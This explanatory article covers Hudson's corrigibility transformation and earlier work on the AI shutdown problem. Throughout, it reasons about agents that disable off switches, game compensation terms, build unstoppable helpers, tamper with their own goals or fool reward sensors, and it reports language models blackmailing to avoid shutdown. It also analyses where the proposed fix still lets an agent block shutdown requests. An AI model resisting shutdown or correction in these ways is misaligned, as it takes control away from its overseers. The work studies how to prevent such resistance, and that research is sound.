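# Rubi Hudson's "Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals": A Method for Making Goals Accept Shutdown

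## The shutdown problem and earlier attempts to solve it

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from its developers, including being shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced this use of the word in "Corrigibility" (2015), but found no way to make an agent both corrigible and useful. Rubi Hudson, a researcher affiliated with the University of Toronto and Principled Agents, proposes a method in "Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals", a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research). The method, called the corrigibility transformation, rewrites almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it has no reason to resist shutdown or correction, yet performs as well as before when nobody intervenes.

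### Why an agent would disable its off switch

The problem is easiest to describe in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is what it does there, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses "goal" to mean the reward function and the discount factor together.

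The action-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It equals E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onward.

As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering coffee, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it sets off now, it delivers on the second step, so the coffee is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But there is an even chance that its owner presses an off switch on the wall before the coffee arrives, so setting off has an action-value of 4.5. If the robot spends its first step unplugging the switch, the coffee comes a step later and is worth only 8.1, but delivery is certain. The robot therefore unplugs the switch, and would do so whenever the chance of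 a press exceeded 10 percent, even though its reward function has no term for survival.

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has the same reason to resist retraining, since it will not bring any coffee if it is retrained to care only about watering plants. Hudson therefore treats shutdown as one kind of update, a switch to the goal of shutting down at once. The problem also arises during training, because an agent that has only partly learned the intended goal has a reason to hide its faults from the people who would correct them. Hudson cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which language models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown.

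In 2021, Turner and colleagues used small environments to study how general the incentive to avoid shutdown is. In one, the agent's first move takes it into a left-hand room, a right-hand room or permanent shutdown. Because only the rooms leave it further options, agents that give the distant future nearly full weight tend to stay on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cautions that this tendency becomes an argument for catastrophe only if agents regard disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown.

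An agent that never resists shutdown is easy to build if it doesn't have to do anything else. If every reward is negative except for a zero at shutdown, the optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe and not very useful. Setting γ to zero in the coffee example has a similar result. Neither action earns a reward on the first step, so the robot has no reason to unplug the switch or fetch the coffee.

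### Five requirements, and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wrote down what a solution would have to do:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It creates new agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
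5. Otherwise it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give something up to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. They considered penalties for deception little better, because the agent still has a reason to search for manipulations that the penalty doesn't cover.

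Utility indifference aims to give an agent as much utility (the number it maximises) as it would lose by being shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a guard's finger on the detonator. An ordinary agent planning to defect would first seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed rescaling the agent's utility so that it expects the same amount whether or not the explosives go off, which leaves it no reason to interfere with the detonator.

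Soares and colleagues applied this to the shutdown button with a correction term. Let U_N be the utility for normal work, U_S the utility for shutting down properly, and a the agent's action before the programmers decide whether to press. The agent receives U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a) if there is one, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it will not get to do, and the second cancels the utility it expected from the shutdown itself. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any U_N to change the odds of a press, but it still shuts down if the button is pressed.

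The agent can exploit its compensation because the amount depends on expectations that the agent can influence. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button then goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction term awards 10 after a press as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Hudson describes the fault as an incentive for the agent to manipulate its own beliefs so that it anticipates high utility just before shutdown.

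The correction term also leaves an agent with no incentive to make the new agents it creates obey shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little extra effort. It will not make the effort, because the correction term offsets the loss in U_S from machines that keep running after a press. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly concludes that indifference methods remove some shutdown incentives but don't secure honesty or obedient successors. Nayebi's alternative splits the agent's utility into five parts and ranks obedience above the task.

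### Learning from the switch, or leaving it out

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

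Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human will allow the plan if it is worth 3 and switch the robot off if it is worth −1, for an average of 1.5. The robot cares about the plan's value to the human, and the human's decision gives it information about that value, so it leaves the off switch alone.

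That reasoning weakens as the robot grows more certain or the human less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Hudson sees a larger difficulty in the assumption that the robot is already trying to serve the human, since getting an AI to do that is an unsolved problem. A robot that wanted only paperclips would learn nothing about how to get them from seeing a human reach for the switch.

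Soares and colleagues had anticipated something close to this. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and work out how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Whether uncertainty leads an agent to accept shutdown therefore depends on what it is uncertain about, and this agent is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal.

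Safely interruptible agents, which Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016, take nearly the opposite approach and keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. The agent learns the best policy for its goal and follows it unless a human interrupts, in which case it obeys. Some algorithms can learn that policy even if the agent doesn't always follow it. Q-learning, a standard one, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action comes next, even if a human actually forces a different one. Interruptions therefore need not lower the estimates, and the agent need not learn to avoid them.

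This works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Once the shutdown button is part of the state, the agent can learn which situations lead to a press and avoid them. A tabular learner in a maze may never represent its own off switch, but a capable general agent that has read about off switches could. Hudson wants a method that still works when the agent knows it exists and knows that people can shut it down.

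### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes letting agents know about shutdown but training them to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a complete history of what happens up to shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer a two-step history with nine paperclips to one with seven, but it has no preference between a two-step and a three-step history, however many paperclips either contains.

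These preferences are incomplete, which differs from rating the two histories as exactly equal. If a POST-agent rated them as equal, adding one paperclip to either history would make the agent prefer that history, but it does not. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains this pattern with a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the target behaviour as choosing each available length with equal probability.

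It sounds as though such an agent would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces so clean a choice. It always gives every length some positive probability, because an agent that put a length at exactly zero could never revise that figure, whatever it later saw. Its real choices are between gambles over the same set of lengths. Under some further assumptions about competent agents, Thornley proves that a POST-agent will not pay a cost merely to shift probability from one length to another. Here is the case Thornley uses, with a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips:

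| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The POST-agent compares the choices separately for each trajectory length, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at every length, and allows it.

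Often neither choice is better at every length. For these cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up a choice's utilities at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The agent then behaves like a person who is certain they cannot change their risk of dying. Such a person would still save for retirement but would see no point in paying for protection.

Hudson's paper objects to this step (the post does not discuss Thornley). When an agent ignores the real odds, very unlikely events can dominate its choices, so it either performs poorly or resists shutdown. For example, an agent with only a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command would give what it could do afterward as much weight as if survival were certain.

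Thornley's examples show both effects. In one, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running a step later. Shutdown is 99 percent likely if it steals and 1 percent likely if it works, so the expected total is $3 for stealing and $100 for working. The agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more at either length. In another example, the paperclip agent treats surviving after resistance as evidence of its power, so it expects ten paperclips if it resists and survives. With equal weights, resistance now scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4.

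Thornley has answers to both. The thief still lets people shut it down, and they can retrain it to dislike theft. The resister ignores the odds of survival, so it will also choose whichever form of resistance takes the least effort. In Thornley's more realistic version of the case, that improves its chance of surviving by one part in ten thousand. Developers can also scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if the lengths followed any distribution they choose. Long survival then need not count for as much as an early end.

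However, in the resistance example, the agent allows shutdown only if the scaling counts the one-step case more than seven times as much as the two-step case. With those weights, the agent would also refuse to give up $1 now for $3 one step later, even if it were 99 percent likely to still be running to collect the money. No scaling fixes the thief example, because stealing comes out ahead at both lengths. Thornley's replies make a dangerous outcome less likely, but they leave much of Hudson's complaint about performance unanswered.

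### From post to revised paper

Hudson's alternative gives the agent a real ability to refuse updates without penalty and bases its reward on what it would expect to achieve by refusing. Hudson set this out in the 2025 Alignment Forum post and promised a formal paper within weeks. The first version of the paper is dated October 20, 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning listed the paper as a poster for 2026. By then, the abstract of *Corrigibility Transformation* also covered overrides partway through an action and tests on language models. Hudson revised the paper again in August 2026. That version is the current statement of the proposal and includes new theorems and a language-model experiment.

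## How the transformation makes a goal accept shutdown

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to care whether updates work. The test is to suppose that, in some situations, a request to update the agent was certain to have no effect. If that would change the agent's best actions, the goal is not corrigible.

The coffee robot's goal fails this test, because the robot unplugs a working off switch but would leave alone a switch that did nothing.

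The definition covers only updates that arrive through designated channels, which the developers choose. A channel could be a stop button, a spoken code phrase, a time limit, or a dead man's switch that requests shutdown when someone tampers with the other channels. Hudson excludes all other routes because an agent that accepted shutdown from any source would be easy for an adversary to manipulate. Whoever controls the designated channels can also redirect a beneficial goal to serve their own interests, so Hudson calls for care in deciding who may use them and for which updates.

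In symbols, let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state here includes the agent's own goal, so P also describes how likely the goal is to change. Now pick any set C of states in which the agent has goal G. The altered probabilities P_C are the same as P, except that designated updates never take effect from states in C. Wherever P gives some probability to an outcome in which a designated update has replaced G, P_C gives that probability to the same outcome with G still in place. The goal G is corrigible if

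A*(s, P) = A*(s, P_C)

for every state s in which the agent has goal G and for every such set C. Here A*(s, P) is the set of actions that an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) might take in s under the probabilities P.

The definition has to hold for every set C because some resistance shows up only when updates work in one place and not in another. Suppose a short route gives a reward of 10, a long route gives 9, and each has a 50% chance of shutdown. An ordinary agent takes the short route if updates work everywhere (5 against 4.5) and also if they work nowhere (10 against 9). But if updates failed only on the long route, the agent would switch to it, because it would expect 9 there and only 5 on the short route. Its goal is not corrigible, because it would avoid updates when it could.

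### Building the new reward

The construction starts by making the goal myopic, which means setting its discount factor to zero. Agents usually resist updates for the sake of rewards they hope to earn later, and a myopic agent ignores later rewards. To give it a reason to fetch the coffee anyway, Hudson pays the agent for the future in advance. Its immediate reward for an action is the action-value under the original goal:

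R_M(s, a) = Q(s, a), with γ_M = 0.

The new goal leads to the same choices as the old one, including the bad ones. Unplugging the switch now earns the robot an immediate 8.1, and setting off earns 4.5, so it still unplugs the switch.

The transformation next gives the agent the option to refuse updates. Each action combines a base action a with a decision about updates. With a₀, the agent takes a and refuses any designated update that arrives meanwhile, and with a₁ it takes a and accepts the update. Refusing carries no penalty. The robot can now set off at once, refuse to shut down, and expect the full 9, so it has no reason to use a step on the switch and resists only by refusing.

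To remove that as well, Hudson pays the agent the value of refusing whether or not it refuses:

R_I(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀), with γ_I = 0.

The agent still ranks base actions as if it were going to refuse, but it no longer gains anything by refusing. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie and completes the corrigibility transformation:

**R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·I(i = 1), with γ_C = 0.**

R_C is the reward under the transformed goal, and s is the current state. The action aᵢ combines the base action a with the decision i, which is 0 if the agent refuses updates and 1 if it accepts them. Q(s, a₀) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took a and refused updates, calculated with the original goal and discount factor. The bonus δ is any positive number, I(i = 1) is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses, and γ_C is the new discount factor.

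Q(s, a₀) also depends on what the agent would do afterward. Hudson calculates it as if the agent pursued the original goal from then on, and so refused later requests. In fact, the agent will still have the transformed goal at the next step and will accept them. If the calculation took this into account, the agent would have a reason to prevent those requests now.

The agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke a shutdown. If it received the bonus only for actual shutdowns, it would favour actions that made shutdown more likely, as the agent in the 2015 paper does when the reward for shutting down is too large. The agent also has no reason to keep itself running to collect more bonuses, since its discount factor is zero. In theory the size of δ doesn't matter, because every base action comes with the same bonus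 for accepting.

Sometimes an update would help with the original goal, for instance by making the agent more capable. For such cases, Hudson suggests giving the agent the larger of the two action-values, Q(s, a₀) or Q(s, a₁), instead of always giving it the value of refusing. The agent then takes the same base actions as before, but it can also have a reason to seek updates that would help it.

### An agent choosing between two paths

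In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent gets a reward of 32 for reaching a target, the discount factor is 0.95, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps, and a detour past a button that disables the requests takes 14. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the agent decides only once, at the start, which path to take and whether to accept a request, and that δ is 1.

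If the agent takes the direct path and refuses any shutdown request, it is certain to arrive, so this choice is worth 32 × 0.95¹⁰ = 19.16. If it accepts shutdown, it arrives only when no request comes, which cuts the value to a tenth, or 1.92. The detour is worth 32 × 0.95¹⁴ = 15.61 whether the agent would accept or refuse, because no request can reach it there.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
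|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 19.16 | 19.16 |
| Direct path, accept | 1.92 | 20.16 |
| Detour, refuse | 15.61 | 15.61 |
| Detour, accept | 15.61 | 16.61 |

Under the original goal, an agent with no way to refuse takes the detour and disables the requests. If it can refuse, it takes the direct path and ignores them. The transformed agent takes the direct path and accepts, which is the worst of the four choices under the original goal. It needs no false beliefs to do this. It can know that it will probably have to stop before it reaches the target, but its reward depends on how well it would have done by refusing.

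### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1 in the revised paper, covers corrigibility and performance. It shows that the transformation makes every basic goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its rewards do not depend on which goal the agent has. Making paperclips is a basic goal, but it stops being basic if the agent is also rewarded for continuing to want paperclips. If the original goal is not basic, the transformation still removes the agent's instrumental reasons to resist updates, but the agent may value keeping its goal for its own sake.

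Because γ_C is zero, the agent's best actions are those with the highest R_C, which depends on what would happen if the agent refused designated updates. An agent that refuses them is unaffected by a guarantee that they won't work, so Q(s, a₀) is the same under P and P_C. The bonus is also the same under both, so the best actions are too, which proves that the transformed goal meets the definition.

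The performance result also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the agent has, apart from changes to the goal itself. The transformed agent can then take the same base actions as an optimal agent with the original goal. Until the first designated request, both agents face the same probabilities and collect the same expected reward, as measured by the original goal. Hudson extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, provided they can fully observe their own goal.

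The condition fails if people treat an agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects the difference to favour the transformed agent, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct. The transformed agent may also save the resources it would have used to resist. In the example, if no request comes, it reaches the target four steps sooner than an original agent that couldn't refuse and had to take the detour.

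"No cost to performance" therefore refers to the time before anyone asks for an update, and doesn't mean that the agent prepares well for one. For example, a robot crane might be able to lift a load quickly, or more slowly in a way that is safe to interrupt. Its developers might penalise any load that falls during a shutdown, but the penalty would not affect the crane's choice, because R_C is based on what happens if the crane refuses to shut down, in which case the load doesn't fall. Hudson proposes using the original goal to ensure that shutdown causes no harm. For that to work, the goal would have to reward the crane for being safe to stop at each moment, not just penalise the damage afterward.

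Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal performs better (Proposition 3.4). The transformed agent follows a policy that would be optimal for the original goal if designated updates never took effect. Any other corrigible goal leads to the same actions whether or not updates take effect, so those actions cannot score higher on the original goal in the case without updates.

An agent with a different goal can still earn more when updates take effect. Suppose an agent can do a quick job worth 4 now or start a longer one worth 9 after discounting, and has a 90 percent chance of being told to shut down after the first step. The transformed agent starts the longer job and earns 0.9 on average. An agent that cares only about the current step also accepts the shutdown, but it does the quick job and earns 4. Hudson acknowledges that another goal can earn more before an update, but attributes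 this to steeper discounting, which makes the agent do worse if no update comes (4 instead of 9 in this example).

### Why the agent must really be able to refuse

Building an ordinary stop button and asking the agent to imagine refusing could give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Utility indifference took a similar approach, and the agent in the coin-toss example built an arm that pressed the button on tails, which raised its compensation from 5 to 10.

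The same trick gains the agent nothing under Hudson's reward. If the coin lands on tails and the arm presses the button, an agent that refuses to shut down still gets nothing from the toss. Refusing is worth 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to build it. Refusing has no effect on how the coin lands, whereas learning that the button wasn't pressed is evidence of heads once the arm is in place.

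Predictions about imagined refusals are also hard to check. If a button reliably cuts the power, then once someone has pressed it, the agent could keep running only in bizarre cases where the power cut failed. Predictions of what it would achieve in those cases could be very unreliable, and nobody could score them for accuracy. If the agent has a real option to refuse, it can sometimes do so, and the developers can compare its predictions with what happens next. Hudson therefore treats the stop button as a request that the agent can turn down.

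The ability to refuse updates is a risk if the transformation fails to change the agent's goal. An agent that still had its original goal would refuse any update it expected to interfere with that goal, and the developers would have given it an easier way to resist than unplugging the switch.

### When the agent would still disable the button

The transformed agent can still resist any update that doesn't come through a designated channel. If a voice command is the only designated channel, the coffee robot has the same reason as before to stop someone from cutting off its electricity. A more capable agent could have a reason to take power from people who might change its goal by other means. Hudson replies that people could interrupt such an attempt through a designated channel. The agent may also expect them to use designated channels first, which would give it less reason to guard against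 the others.

The agent may also disable a designated button if doing so doesn't lower its transformed reward. If the detour in the example took 10 steps, both paths would have a transformed reward of 20.16, and the agent might choose either. If the detour took 9 steps, its transformed reward would be 21.17, and the agent would always take it. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The goal is still corrigible, even though the button no longer works, because the agent would choose the same path if the requests had no effect.

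Hudson notes that developers therefore have to make designated channels hard to disrupt, and suggests giving agents incentives to act conservatively so that they don't prevent shutdown by accident. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) similarly relied on physical design measures to keep an agent from disabling its button. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) pointed out a problem for utility indifference: an agent might dismantle even a well-protected button to use its physical or computational resources for something else. A transformed agent might do the same if those resources are worth more to it than the effort of removing them.

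A dead man's switch that requests shutdown when the button is disabled would help, though it wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling the button. The agent judges each action as if it would refuse any shutdown request that followed, so the switch doesn't make disabling the button look any worse. But when the request came, the agent would accept it and shut down. If the button broke by itself, the agent would have no reason to fix it, since repairs take effort and a working button doesn't increase the value of refusing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the original 2015 account of corrigibility also included a tendency to repair broken safety measures.

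A more serious difficulty is that the agent must lose nothing by refusing, either through the act itself or through how people respond to it. Suppose people can see the agent's refusals and respond to half of them by cutting its power. On the direct path, a request comes 90 percent of the time, so the agent now has a 45 percent chance of losing power if it refuses. The value of the direct path with refusal falls from 19.16 to 10.54, while the detour is still worth 15.61. Adding the bonus for accepting gives 11.54 for the direct path and 16.61 for the detour, so the agent disables the requests after all. In this example, it does so once people cut its power after more than about a fifth of refusals.

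The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether designated updates take effect, and pulling the plug isn't one. The agent would take the detour even if designated updates were certain to fail, because people would still pull the plug after a refusal. The agent therefore meets the definition of corrigibility even though it deliberately prevents anyone from asking it to shut down.

Hudson's point that people may use designated channels first is less reassuring here, because the agent's reward is based on what would happen if it refused. In that case, people would already have tried the designated channel without success. The point does hold on the direct path, where the agent would accept the first request and nobody would need to pull the plug.

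When a refusal might fail, Hudson suggests basing the reward only on cases in which it succeeds. This would make the direct path worth 19.16 again and should cause little distortion when failures are extremely rare. If people often pull the plug, however, the problem from the coin toss returns, because the agent could arrange for them to pull it mainly when things are going badly. Its successful refusals would then look more valuable than they are.

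## Interruptions, new agents and self-modification

Hudson's definition of corrigibility compares outcomes that differ only in which goal the agent has. A real stop button often changes more than the goal. If someone presses it while a robot is carrying coffee across the kitchen, it also changes where the coffee ends up.

### Overriding an action partway through

Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the agent's best actions don't depend on what the world would be like after an interruption. Formally, let P_I be any set of probabilities that agrees with P on every outcome in which no designated update takes effect, and distributes the remaining probability among the other outcomes in any way. A corrigible goal is interruptible if its best actions are the same under P and every such P_I.

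A goal can be corrigible without being interruptible. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on the current step, and it gets 10 if the coffee is on the table when the step ends. Its goal is corrigible because the reward doesn't depend on which goal it has afterward. There is a 50 percent chance that someone stops the robot midway. If nobody does, carrying the cup by hand always works and pushing it on a trolley works 80 percent of the time. If being stopped always prevented delivery, carrying would have an expected reward of 5 and the trolley 4. But if half of all stopped trolleys would still roll to the table, the trolley's expected reward rises to 6.5. The robot then chooses the trolley because an interruption is less likely to prevent the coffee from arriving.

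Proposition 3.3 shows that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to do this. Its reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused updates, and a refused update cannot interrupt anything. Carrying the cup therefore scores 10 and using the trolley scores 8, regardless of where the trolley would roll if stopped. The bonus for accepting is the same for both, so the robot carries the cup and lets people stop it.

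The proof relies on Hudson's simplifying assumption that refusing updates is always best for the original goal. If interruptions could sometimes help that goal, an agent pursuing it might accept some at later steps. The predicted value of refusing now would then depend on how those later interruptions turned out.

Hudson calls a goal non-consequentialist if it is myopic and its reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so that R(s, a, s′) = f(s, a). According to Theorem 3.5, every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist if the available actions are rich enough. The proof generalises the trolley example. If rewards depend on outcomes and people can interrupt two actions, changing what follows an interruption can make the worse action as good as the better one. This changes the set of best actions, so the goal is not interruptible.

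The name "non-consequentialist" is slightly misleading, because the transformed reward still includes a forecast of everything the original goal values. But the agent receives that forecast value for its choice even if the coffee later spills.

"Rich enough" also has a precise meaning. For every action, there must be an action that gives a designated update more probability than the total amount by which the two differ on outcomes without an update. This condition fails for any action that rules out updates. If the other action leads to an update 30 percent of the time, it puts 30 percentage points less on outcomes without one, so the two differ there by at least 30 points, and the update's probability cannot exceed that difference. The theorem as stated therefore applies only where every action carries some chance of an update, which excludes an agent that can refuse updates with certainty.

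### Agents that build other agents

An agent with the transformed goal could still prefer to build helpers that nobody can stop. Suppose a helper is worth 10 to the coffee robot if it finishes its work, and there is a 40 percent chance that someone tells it to stop. An obedient helper is then worth 6 on average, while a disobedient one is worth 10. The robot's option to refuse updates to itself doesn't change either figure. Utility indifference also failed to remove this incentive.

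Hudson extends the refusal option to cover updates to secondary agents, which are any agents that the first agent creates and any that those agents create in turn. If the robot can refuse updates on the helper's behalf, an obedient helper is also worth 10. The robot's reward is calculated as if it refuses all such updates, and it gets the usual bonus for accepting them. In the 2025 post, Hudson requires all of an agent's still-active predecessors to approve any update to it.

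An obedient helper may still cost more to build. If it costs 1 more, it scores 9 and the robot still prefers the disobedient one. Hudson therefore adds a penalty for creating any agent whose goal is not recursively corrigible. A recursively corrigible goal is a corrigible goal that leads its agent to create only agents with recursively corrigible goals. The penalised reward is

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P·I(a ∈ A_NRC), with γ_P = 0.

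Here A_NRC is the list of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals, and δ_P is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest action-values. Every action on the list therefore scores lower than every action off it. Theorem 3.6 shows that applying the transformation to this penalised goal, with the wider refusal option, produces a recursively corrigible goal.

Under the theorem, the agent also loses no performance before the first designated request, but only as measured by the penalised goal. A robot that settles for the helper worth 9 loses nothing by that measure, although it could have had one worth 10 under the original goal. Hudson acknowledged in the post that making secondary agents corrigible might slightly reduce performance.

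Much of the difficulty lies in listing which actions to penalise. Hudson has no general definition of what counts as creating an agent, and suggests that developers could for now list actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would miss an agent that gives an existing model new instructions or pays someone else to do the training. Hudson doubts that a complete definition is possible but hopes that a trained system could learn the category. A system that penalised too many actions would perform somewhat worse but still create only recursively corrigible agents.

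The mechanism for refusing updates doesn't exist either, and Hudson describes it as an engineering challenge. With it, a single ancestor whose own transformation had failed could also block updates to every agent below it. If some updates would help the original goal, the agent might have to compare every combination of acceptances and refusals, which is more than a million combinations with 20 helpers.

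*Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson, 2024), published a year before the transformation, argued that the requirement about new agents isn't part of corrigibility. It would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to create an incorrigible one, but also for it to start a nuclear war or steer an asteroid into the Earth. Hudson regards all three as failures of safe exploration, which means acting without causing drastic or irreversible harm. The remedy would be to make the whole goal favour low-impact, reversible outcomes, and to limit corrigibility to preventing resistance to shutdown or modification.

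Hudson remained open to this view in 2025. It would remove the need for both the list and the shared refusal machinery, but the agent would have to value reversibility enough to give up what it could gain from an unstoppable helper, which is 4 in the example. *Simplifying Corrigibility* acknowledges that nobody has such a goal ready to use.

### Changing its own goal

An agent can also have a reason to cause its goal to change. Suppose a robot trained to fetch coffee has learned to value whatever its current reward function scores highly. The two goals would have led to the same behaviour during training if the reward function never changed. But this robot could replace its reward function with one that awards 100 for an empty kitchen.

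Hudson calls this goal tampering and defines it by capping the value of each outcome at what that outcome would be worth if the agent still had its present goal. A goal encourages tampering if the cap changes the agent's best actions. An empty kitchen is worth nothing to a robot that still has the coffee reward function, so the cap removes the robot's reason to rewrite that function.

The transformation prevents tampering by giving the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. When the robot rewrites its reward function, it has already received the reward for that step, and its discount factor of zero gives no weight to later rewards. For the same reason, it gains nothing by acting to distort its own predictions, whereas an agent under utility indifference might. Theorem 4.1 extends the result to any wrongly learned goal that matches the transformed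 reward whenever the agent's goal stays the same, provided the discount factor is still zero.

To see why that proviso matters, suppose the robot can earn 10 at each of two steps by fetching coffee, or use the first step to rewrite its reward function and earn 100 at the second. If it has learned to give the second reward a weight of 0.2, rewriting is worth 20, compared with 12 for fetching coffee twice.

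Hudson also argues that only non-consequentialist goals can avoid tampering under every such learning error (Proposition 4.2). Developers can't delay tampering until an action is over, as they can with designated updates. The proposition assumes that, for any action and any goal, another action has the same effects on the outside world but makes the agent more likely to end up with that goal. This assumption fails if the set of actions is finite, because at least one action then makes the goal as likely as any action can.

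A harder problem is that the system making the forecast could learn the wrong version of the original goal. If it predicts a value of 100 for rewriting the reward function, the robot receives 100 as soon as it chooses to rewrite it. Giving the reward early doesn't help, because the mistake is already in the forecast.

Hudson gave two replies to this in the 2025 post. The agent learns to predict rewards under the original goal while pursuing the transformed one, so training already counts against some mistaken versions. Developers could also switch the agent between several corrigible goals during training and check each prediction against the goal the agent had when it made the prediction. A prediction that counted rewards from a replacement goal would then be inaccurate.

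Both measures should make the error less likely, but neither is part of Theorem 4.1. The second also depends on whether the switches in training resemble the changes an agent might later make to itself.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that deceives its reward system without changing its goal. If the robot's reward comes from a camera, the robot could hold a picture of coffee in front of it, and an accurate forecast would give that plan a high value. Hudson answers that people can update a corrigible agent to stop this, though they would first have to notice the deception.

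### The assumption of causal decision theory

Hudson's 2025 post assumes that agents follow causal decision theory, which means they choose actions based on what those actions would cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice would be evidence for. Under functional decision theory, it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

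In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso objected that current language models can choose to follow one of the other theories, and that future systems probably will too. Garriga-Alonso also questioned whether reinforcement learning produces causal reasoners. Training adjusts a whole policy, which applies in every situation, and to Garriga-Alonso this seemed closer to functional decision theory than to making one decision at a time.

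Hudson agreed that language models can follow theories other than causal decision theory but expected training to select against them. If it didn't, developers could fine-tune a model on examples of causal reasoning or add causal decision theory to the written principles they train it to follow. Hudson worried that this wouldn't be robust. He tells readers who doubt that training will produce causal reasoners to treat causal decision theory as part of the design.

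The objection applies when an agent treats one decision as settling what it does at other steps. If an agent knows its state and cares only about the current reward, causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same choice, because the transformed reward depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the robot can either fetch coffee twice or rewrite its reward function. If it considers only the first step, it fetches the coffee. But if it chooses one plan for both steps and weights their rewards equally, it rewrites the function, because that earns an average of 50 while fetching coffee twice earns an average of 10. It does this even though it receives each reward before acting.

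Such an agent could also have a reason to refuse shutdown. If the bonus for accepting is 1, accepting a request at the first step earns 11 once, while refusing earns 10 twice. Accepting still earns more within any single step, but the agent no longer compares rewards one step at a time. All the guarantees of corrigible behaviour, including those for interruptions and new agents, assume that it does, so they weaken in this case.

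Hudson said the work's two main theoretical limitations are that it relies on causal decision theory and doesn't define what counts as creating an agent. He predicts that neither will cause problems until AI is moderately or even strongly superhuman. If Garriga-Alonso is right about current models, the reliance on causal decision theory could matter sooner.

### Should corrigibility be the only goal?

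The AI safety researcher Max Harms rejects adding corrigibility to another goal. Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), is to train an agent to want only to be corrigible. Harms means more by "corrigible" than Hudson does. The agent should regard itself as a possibly flawed tool and actively help its principal, the person it serves, find and fix any flaws. One of Harms's imaginary agents keeps a searchable journal of its thoughts for this purpose.

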